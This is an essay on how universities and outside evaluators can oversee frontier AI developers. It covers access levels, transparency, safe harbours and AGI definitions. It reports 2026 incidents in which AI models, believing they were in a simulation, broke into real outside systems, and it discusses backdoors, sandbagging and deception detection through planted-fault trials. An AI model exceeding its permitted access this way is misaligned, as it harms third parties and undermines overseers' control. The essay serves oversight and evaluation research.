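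The Swiss model Apertus is closer to a university project. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. According to its developers' technical report, *Apertus* (2025), it comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests and matches or beats some models whose makers publish only the weights. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixteenth of the threshold in Google's suggested definition of a frontier model, and Horizon could perform that many operations in about two weeks.

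Neither model competes with frontier models. They are useful for oversight mainly because Ai2 and the Swiss team publish the data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can study how the models were made. If Olmo gives a suspiciously good answer, a scientist can search the training data to see whether the model memorised it. A group with enough compute can remove one kind of document, train the model again and measure what changes. The methods scientists develop this way may help them examine company models.

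Methods developed on smaller models may also fail to transfer to frontier systems. Researchers cannot use a small model to study a danger that appears only in much more capable ones, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for building frontier models. A test that detects deception in a 32-billion-parameter model could fail on a model that is better at recognising tests. Universities can do the groundwork on public models, but someone still has to test the results on a frontier system.

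### Mathematics and physics in the autumn of 2026

For several months, university mathematicians and physicists have had to work alongside companies' AI systems that produce results faster than they can. Their experience is the best available evidence of what academics can add when AI does much of the discovery.

On October 5, 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams released *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took roughly n^2 steps for a list of n numbers, and most experts assumed that the exponent could not be lowered. The paper lowers it to 1.9992. It also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The practical gain is tiny, about 1% for 3SUM on a list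 of a million numbers even if the new method has no extra overhead. But computer scientists had based many arguments about the difficulty of other problems on the assumptions that these two exponents could not be lowered, and the paper shows that both assumptions are false.

Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof. The two scientists then simplified and strengthened it, which improved the result itself and went beyond checking or explaining it. But nobody outside Anthropic could have started the work without the company's consent, because the model was not for sale.

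Outsiders had a later and smaller part in OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On October 26 the company released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on.

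The committee's approval was useful even though a computer had already checked every step, because a program can confirm only that a conclusion follows from the definitions it receives. Experts must judge whether those definitions capture what physicists mean by the theory. They also know the literature well enough to see whose ideas a proof uses. However, the committee gave its verdict after OpenAI had published, so it could correct the record but not delay the announcement.

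Checking mattered even more for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof on November 20. The proof was too long for anyone to read, at 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The volunteers and academics who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could check the proof because Anthropic had released everything they needed. Their tools also came out of years of largely academic work.

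### The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster

The most bitter case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge but had not yet published. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing of this work.

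OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used the company's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model. Both accounts may be sincere, since a rumour that a method works can be enough to direct a rival towards it. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because OpenAI holds most of the records that would show what its staff and agents knew.

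On the day in November that Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster also published a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can occur with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the related Euler equations. Buckmaster, a university mathematician, thus helped produce a result that goes beyond OpenAI's. But he worked with someone at a rival company, which suggests that academics now need access to a strong model to compete on problems like this one.

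| Result | What the company supplied | What outside scientists supplied | Who set the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | A proof from Anthropic's internal model | A simpler and stronger proof | Anthropic controlled the model; the two scientists wrote the paper |
| Yang–Mills | OpenAI's computer-checked proof | Expert review and a correction about credit | OpenAI chose when to publish |
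| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, Claude and the proof | Independent checks, with tools they had helped to build | Anthropic's side chose when to publish; anyone could check |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI's agents and compute | By Buckmaster's account, the method; OpenAI denies it | OpenAI chose when to publish and holds most of the records |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Alpöge and heavy use of AI | Buckmaster, as joint author | The joint authors, though they depended on AI systems |

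The companies supplied the models in these cases and usually decided when the work became public. The scientists had the most influence where they were named authors and the least where they reviewed a finished result. Their unpublished ideas had very little protection. A university could improve this by depositing dated copies of unpublished work with a neutral archive. It could also insist on contracts that bar a developer from using scientists' prompts in its own research and let an independent auditor check compliance.

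### Whether the checkers will stay

Such work needs experts, and many young mathematicians doubt that they have a future in universities. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all had answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so that release cannot explain their pessimism.

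The survey measured expectations, and some of these people will stay after all. It also covered a different group from the AI PhDs whom Stanford HAI counted, so both findings could be true. Some students may be choosing university jobs in AI while others lose confidence in the subjects that AI is changing. That would weaken oversight overall. The Yang–Mills committee's judgement was useful because its members understood the physics, and a panel that assesses a model's help with biological weapons will need biologists. If young scientists leave these fields because AI makes the discoveries, fewer people will be able to check whether its results are correct.

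Mathematics is also unusually easy for outsiders to assess. A proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, and anyone can check it with Lean. The evidence for a developer's claim that its model rarely deceives people lies in the model, the tests and the records of use, so an academic who receives only a summary of the results can do little more than ask questions. The events of 2026 are good evidence that university scientists can judge work they could not have produced, provided they have all of it, but no evidence that developers will share as much when the result could delay a product.

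### What would settle the question

A direct test would be to hide known faults in a model and see who finds them. Suppose a regulator has 20 faults planted in a copy of Heron, the hypothetical frontier model. One might be a secret phrase that makes the model give dangerous advice. The regulator then gives the copy to three teams that do not know what to look for: the developer's own testers, a university team with the same access and compute, and a university team with the same access but only the compute that public programmes provide.

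If both university teams did about as well as the developer's, access would be the main obstacle and more public chips would add little to this kind of oversight. If only the well-equipped university team did well, programmes like NAIRR would be the right remedy. If neither did well, universities would have to rebuild their expertise before they could be useful overseers, whatever powers they received. The regulator would have to repeat the trial with different teams and faults, because a single brilliant or careless team could decide the result of one trial.

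The overlap between the teams would matter more than their scores. Suppose the developer's testers found 14 of the 20 faults and the academics found ten. If four of those ten were faults that the developer had missed, the two groups together would have found 18, which would strongly support joint testing. If all ten were among the developer's 14, the academics would have added only independent confirmation, which may still be worth having when the public does not trust the developer.

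Deliberately hidden faults can only be of kinds that somebody has already thought of. A public register could cover other kinds by recording, for every serious fault in a released frontier model, who found it first, what access they had and how much compute they used. Developers would also have to report the faults their own staff found before release, because otherwise the register would overstate how much outsiders contribute. After a year or two, it would show whether university scientists find problems that the companies miss, and which resources they need to find them.

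## What outsiders can see of company research

Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims only as far as their access allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor, which is a secret trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

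### Six levels of access

The table starts with the access every customer has and ends with the access almost no outsider has.

| Access | What an outsider can do | A claim it helps to check | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask questions and read the answers | The product refuses dangerous requests | What the model could do without its filters |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | The model lacks a dangerous ability and is not just refusing to use it | Abilities that the chosen examples do not bring out |
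| Internal reasoning records | Read the working that a model writes before it answers | The model failed a test because the task was too hard, not because it held back | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Weights | Examine and alter the numbers inside the model | The model has no hidden harmful behaviour | How the model came to be that way |
| Training data | Search the material the model learned from | High scores reflect ability, not memorised answers | How the finished model behaves |
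| Unreleased models in internal use | Test them and see what staff use them for | The company's most capable systems are under control | Whatever the company does not record |

Rare faults are hard to find through the public interface. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. A tester would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer even once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. Many developers limit how often a customer can ask. If Heron's developer also showed log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each word, the tester could calculate the probability of a particular dangerous answer with far fewer questions, though only for wordings the tester thinks of.

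Scientists can already examine the weights of open-weight models, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best of these about four months behind the best closed ones. Outsiders can therefore study a fairly recent level of capability in depth, though not in the models that most people use. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried full access to the inside of a closed model by January 2026. Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

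Outside testers are often as short of time as they are of access. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but in 2025 outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that teams with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Hassabis's proposed maximum of 30 days includes 20 to 22 working days, so it would just meet the European standard if developers used the full period.

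*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first of its four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best audits so far reach the first level, and the top two levels are not yet technically possible. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and so stand to gain from the growth of auditing, but their description of current practice does not flatter their own field.

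### What developers publish

According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and only four with open-source training code. Companies offered 45 of the 95 through an interface that lets customers use a model but not download it. Without the code, outsiders cannot repeat the training or check whether the developer took the safety measures it describes.

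The broadest measure of company openness is an annual index that scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for lowest, at 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

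Some of this fall is due to a harder test, in which 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine stayed the same. But companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025, according to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published a year earlier, which the new questions cannot explain.

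The answers to individual questions are more useful to an overseer than the totals:

- Four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it.
- Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.
- Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks.
- Five disclosed that they give outside researchers free use of the model.
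- None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

Wan and colleagues argue that secrecy is largely a choice, because some companies disclose nearly everything that others withhold. IBM's example only partly supports this, because IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and so had much less to protect than a developer that spends hundreds of millions. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe.

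### What companies choose to study

Outsiders can read the research a company publishes, but it covers some dangers much better than others. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). An OpenAI model helped to sort them and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint work twice, the researchers credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

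By this measure, universities produced 3,578 papers and companies 1,527, but the company papers received more citations (119,845 compared with 78,858). Company safety research concentrated on work done before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". These topics accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

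| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Companies devoted a much smaller share of their papers to misinformation and medicine than universities did, but about twice the share to accuracy, presumably because customers complain about wrong answers. This makes the pattern less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. Neither group did much research on how chatbots influence their users, and none of the papers covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

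Strauss and colleagues offer three explanations. Companies have little reason to publish evidence that their products harm people, because plaintiffs and regulators could use it. Much alignment research grew out of concern about extinction, which directs attention to the model rather than the products built on it. Only the companies hold the records of what happens after release, such as conversations, errors and complaints. The last explanation seems strongest to me, because universities have no product to protect and still study these problems very little. The first two may explain why companies don't fill the gap themselves.

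A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and a count of publications misses work that a company keeps to itself, such as a careful but unpublished study of addiction. Outside overseers cannot use unpublished research, so for them the effect is similar to the research not having been done.

No comparable count seems to have followed, and the data stop well before the events of 2026. Later evidence on disclosure supports the same conclusion. On the 2025 index, companies earned an average of only 25% of the points available for data on how people use their models. Anthropic did better than most, having published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. But Strauss and colleagues note that the company's tool for this covers users of its own app, not the businesses that build products on its models.

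One proposal would treat usage records somewhat like financial trading data, with access in tiers. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand anything. Differential privacy, which adds small random errors to the records, would prevent anyone from identifying an individual. This would suit questions about large groups, such as whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in some languages. It would be less useful for studying a rare and serious harm, where the details of a few conversations matter most.

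### Legal risk and safe harbours

Scientists who test a released model without the developer's help may violate its terms of use. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, and the company may close their accounts or even sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, for research done in good faith that follows rules for reporting findings. The promise not to suspend accounts needs some independent way to decide who counts as a researcher, or the company could still shut out its critics.

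The transparency index now covers whether companies disclose a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. Such a policy is useful, but the company can change it, and it does not bind prosecutors or other firms whose systems a test might affect. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lawmakers as well as developers to create safe harbours. These would protect only testers who follow established good practice, so that people could not escape liability for damage by calling it research.

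"Safe harbor" can also mean legal protection for companies. Strauss and colleagues think developers will need some protection from lawsuits before they open their records, just as American banks are protected from civil suits when they report suspicious transactions in good faith. This would encourage disclosure, but if the protection were too broad, people harmed by a product could lose their claims because the company had disclosed information about it. In its blueprint for federal law, OpenAI itself opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" for developers. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the act of disclosure against a company while leaving it liable for the harm.

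Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. In software security, the finder usually tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed time. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adapts this practice to AI. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws and company programmes that accept reports of all flaws, not only security holes. It also recommends a central body to pass reports on, because different companies' models often share weaknesses.

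Safe harbours protect researchers but do not give them more access. Protected researchers still see only the released product and pay for most of the testing, and the company may replace the model before anyone can repeat their results.

### Evaluators inside the company

Placing evaluators inside a company, as Amodei and some members of Congress propose, would give outsiders the most complete view. A visiting tester, by contrast, examines one version of a model for a few days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions from such a visit can become misleading within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

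An embedded evaluator could read Heron's risk assessment before training started. During training, the evaluator would have an account with permission to view test results but not to copy the model, and would interview the staff who ran the tests. When the company began using Heron for its own research, the evaluator would check which systems the model could reach and whether anyone was monitoring it. If managers told the public that Heron had passed its tests, the evaluator could compare that statement with the full results.

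Outside testers now have much less access than an embedded evaluator would. When the evaluation organisation METR assessed one of OpenAI's models in 2025, OpenAI assured it that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such an assurance has some value, since a company that lied would risk exposure by its own staff, but METR lacked the access to check it.

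The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and moves them between sites so that they do not grow too close to the operators. Resident evaluators at AI companies would need similar rotation, an employer other than the company, and a right to report to a regulator without the company's permission. Without that right, they would be unable to use what they learned. Even with it, the public would depend on the regulator to pass on what mattered.

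### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests, as it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed one, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

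Without the companies' own reports, the public would probably have learned very little. The affected organisations might have noticed an intruder, but their records would not necessarily have shown that it was an AI model, whose model it was, or that it was taking part in a test. Only the developer could know what instructions the model had received. The most important finding for safety also came from records that no victim had. Anthropic used them to conclude that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

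UK government testers also reported a further incident with an Anthropic model, separate from the company's four. This is a single case, but it shows that outsiders with enough access can find and report such behaviour. People who could only use the released products had no realistic way to do so.

The disclosures deserve credit, but nobody outside the companies can tell how complete they are. A developer might have missed an intrusion or decided not to mention it. OpenAI's honesty also brought it a class action and heavy criticism. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site hostile to the company, even said that OpenAI's appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its foundation's board that September looked like a public relations move. If companies that disclose problems fare worse than those that stay silent, voluntary reporting will tend to decline.

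Compulsory reporting would help if the rule covered the right events. OpenAI's blueprint, published the month before the company's disclosure, would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, this would not cover a model that breaks into another company's systems during testing, before release. A better rule would cover any model that affects people or systems outside the developer, released or not.

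Someone must also collect the incident reports in one place. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that no single body in the jurisdictions it covered had a complete picture of reported incidents. Eleven of the twenty had an organisation that evaluates AI, but almost no law attached consequences to those organisations' findings, so officials could learn that a model was dangerous and have no legal duty to act.

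### Why developers limit access, and what would answer them

Developers have real reasons for caution. The table matches the main ones with safeguards, mostly from Charnock and colleagues.

| Reason | What could go wrong | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Evaluators work out a model's design from detailed outputs, or a thief steals the weights through their access | The company runs the evaluators' tools on its own servers, so the weights never leave | The company controls the servers and can watch the tests |
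| Misuse | Someone leaks a method of defeating the safeguards, or misuses a version without them | Vetted staff, temporary accounts and a log of everything they do | Vetting takes time and may exclude good scientists |
| Trade secrets | An evaluator who works with several companies carries ideas between them | Secure reading rooms, and secrets shared with only part of the team | The rest of the team must trust colleagues' summaries |
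| Staff time | Supporting evaluators delays a release | Standard contracts and one employee who coordinates the work | Small developers bear a proportionally larger cost |

Companies in other industries already show auditors and potential buyers highly sensitive information under such terms. But a leak at an AI company could do more damage than the embarrassment of leaked accounts, because leaked weights would permanently give anyone access to a frontier model.

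Newer techniques might reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where an evaluator can test a model without seeing the model and without the company seeing the test. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data, such as that certain documents were not in it, without revealing the data. Neither is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already safely offer a middle level of access that includes fine-tuning, log-probabilities and detailed descriptions of the company's own tests. Developers have given outsiders fine-tuning access and log-probabilities before, so it is hard to argue that either is too dangerous in principle.

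Companies can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing information. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers remove security details, trade secrets and proprietary information from their public safety reports. That is reasonable, but "proprietary" could cover almost anything. Brundage and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the public would receive a shortened report, while the board and in some cases a regulator would receive the full one. If a regulator always received the full report, officials could check whether each deletion was justified.

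### How much access is enough

The value of an outside evaluation depends on how likely the evaluator is to notice when a safety claim is false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Heron has a serious hidden fault, and a team with limited access would find it 40% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 6% (0.1 × 0.6 divided by 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9). If greater access let the team find the fault 90% of the time, finding nothing would reduce the chance to about 1%. Both reports would state that the team found no serious fault, but the first would provide little evidence that Heron is safe to release.

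Researchers could measure these detection rates without any developer's permission by running the hidden-fault trial from the previous section on an open-weight model, this time to compare levels of access. They would randomly assign equally skilled teams to the levels and give each team 20 working days. Some teams could only ask the model questions, others could also fine-tune it or read its reasoning, and the rest would have its weights. Studies of open models suggest that the teams with the weights would find the most faults, but a regulator needs to know how many more faults each level reveals and how many false alarms it causes.

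A second trial should measure how much each kind of access puts the model's secrets at risk. Security specialists would pose as dishonest evaluators and try to extract those secrets. If fine-tuning revealed many more faults and almost no secrets, a developer would have little excuse for refusing it. If full access to the weights revealed only a few more faults and let the specialists steal the model, regulators should reserve that access for the most dangerous systems or require evaluators to work at the company's premises.

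Studying the incidents of 2026 could show how much access outsiders need to monitor a company's own use of its models, which planted faults cannot show. The developers could give independent reviewers the complete records of each incident, and the reviewers could work out, for each level of access, who would have noticed it first and how many days after it happened. If only someone with access to the company's internal logs would have noticed most of the incidents, testing before release would not be enough, however long it lasted.

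## Who decides that a system has reached AGI level?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips used to train the model, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

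Neither statement changed anyone's legal duties. The American review of Astra was voluntary, and the EU can use its power to evaluate a model only once the model is on the market, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. A rule that applied only to AGI-level systems would need a test and someone with the authority to apply it. Several tests already exist, and they give different results.

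### What the main definitions measure

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI comes from its 2018 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* summarises Google DeepMind's scale of levels. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis gave Axios a definition based on the brain. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of AI tests, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

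| Definition | What it measures | Where AGI begins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work | A highly autonomous system outperforms people at most economically valuable work |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Performance against skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | "Competent AGI", which matches the median skilled adult |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | A score of 100% |
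| Hassabis | The cognitive powers of the human brain | The system has all of them |
| ARC Prize | Learning | The system can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can |

Hassabis's definition is stricter than his own company's scale. A system could match the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks and still lack one of the brain's abilities. DeepMind's 2025 update put existing systems at "emerging AGI", the level below "competent". Hassabis's definition has no agreed list of abilities to check, so two honest examiners could disagree about whether a system had met it.

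The method of Hendrycks and colleagues is the easiest to follow step by step. It scores ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on intelligence tests. The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. Retrieving memories, for example, is worth six points for fluency and four for not inventing facts. An examiner sets tasks for each skill and adds up the points. The questions aren't fixed, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

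GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored ten out of ten for both reading and writing and mathematics, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning and six for hearing. It scored four each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, three for speed, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4.

Adding the scores is the weak point. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat a total lack of memory as no worse than a total lack of speed, although a system that retains nothing lacks something essential to intelligence. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a single figure can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores. That is good scientific advice, but a law that attached duties to AGI would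 still need a single answer on whether a system qualifies.

### How GPT-6 Astra fares

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of work, and Astra's results on work are mixed. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When has AGI really arrived?"), 吴 (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes. A system that fails more than half of such a test does not obviously outperform people at most paid work. But people fail office tasks too, and only evidence from workplaces could show whether employers can replace them with Astra.

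The case for calling Astra AGI is stronger on learning. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the aim. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. With OpenAI's own tools for saving hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real life often lacks.

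Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% seems to come from help with memory. This matters under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who argue that workarounds such as very long contexts compensate for a missing long-term memory without supplying one. Their published scores cover GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra has no official score. But if Astra earned full marks on the other nine abilities and still could not store new memories, it would score 90% and would not count as AGI under their definition. Brockman could therefore say "I think we're there" about a model that does not meet another serious definition, and neither side would have the facts wrong.

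*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. Under an economic definition the answer was unclear, because there was too little evidence of AI replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another examiner might reach different results. Better evidence about the systems would not settle whether they are AGI, because the definitions measure different things.

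### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and for several years its rights to OpenAI's technology were set to end when OpenAI reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that happened. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* describes how this gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and recover its technology, and gave Microsoft a reason to slow the process down. Willison cites a report that an earlier agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a test because a narrow product like the iPhone can also earn billions.

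In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on it:

- OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive sale of access to the models through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

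Microsoft's rights to the models and products no longer depended on the panel. They would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

The announcement described the panel in a single sentence, as TechRadar noted. It did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, or which definition of AGI they would apply. A panel of economists and a panel of psychologists might well have reached different verdicts on the same model. The panel could only verify a declaration by OpenAI, so it could not have acted if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. Its decision would have moved money and licences between two companies, but would not have determined whether a model was safe to release.

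The clause lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but on April 27 they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that this ended the AGI clause, and eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* reports that the payments no longer depend on technical progress. In September, Brockman confirmed that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He could welcome the AGI era with little consequence, since declaring AGI no longer deprived Microsoft of anything.

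### Compute, revenue and benchmark scores

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the word AGI and set measurable thresholds instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that larger training runs have produced more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can also estimate the figure before training begins, when no other test is possible.

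As hardware improves, a growing number of ordinary models cross a fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may need less compute and stay below a fixed threshold.

California and New York impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares small companies and is easy to check from a developer's accounts. But revenue is a poor sign of danger, because a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had any customers.

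Benchmark scores are closer to what overseers care about. Hassabis wants his standards body to update its qualifying benchmarks regularly, and it would have to do so very often. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A 50% threshold would have covered no models in July and seven of the listed releases by November. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy by describing a statistical method that places models on one scale even if they took different tests. The body could then retire a benchmark once models score near the maximum and keep its threshold at the same point on the scale.

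A score also depends on how the examiner runs the test. With a threshold of 80%, Astra would count as a frontier model in one of ARC Prize's set-ups but not in the other. In the standard set-up, its score rose from 17.5% to 62.7% when testers raised its reasoning effort from low to maximum. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute also says that limiting the compute an agent may use in a test changes its measured ability. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the tools and the budget as well as the score.

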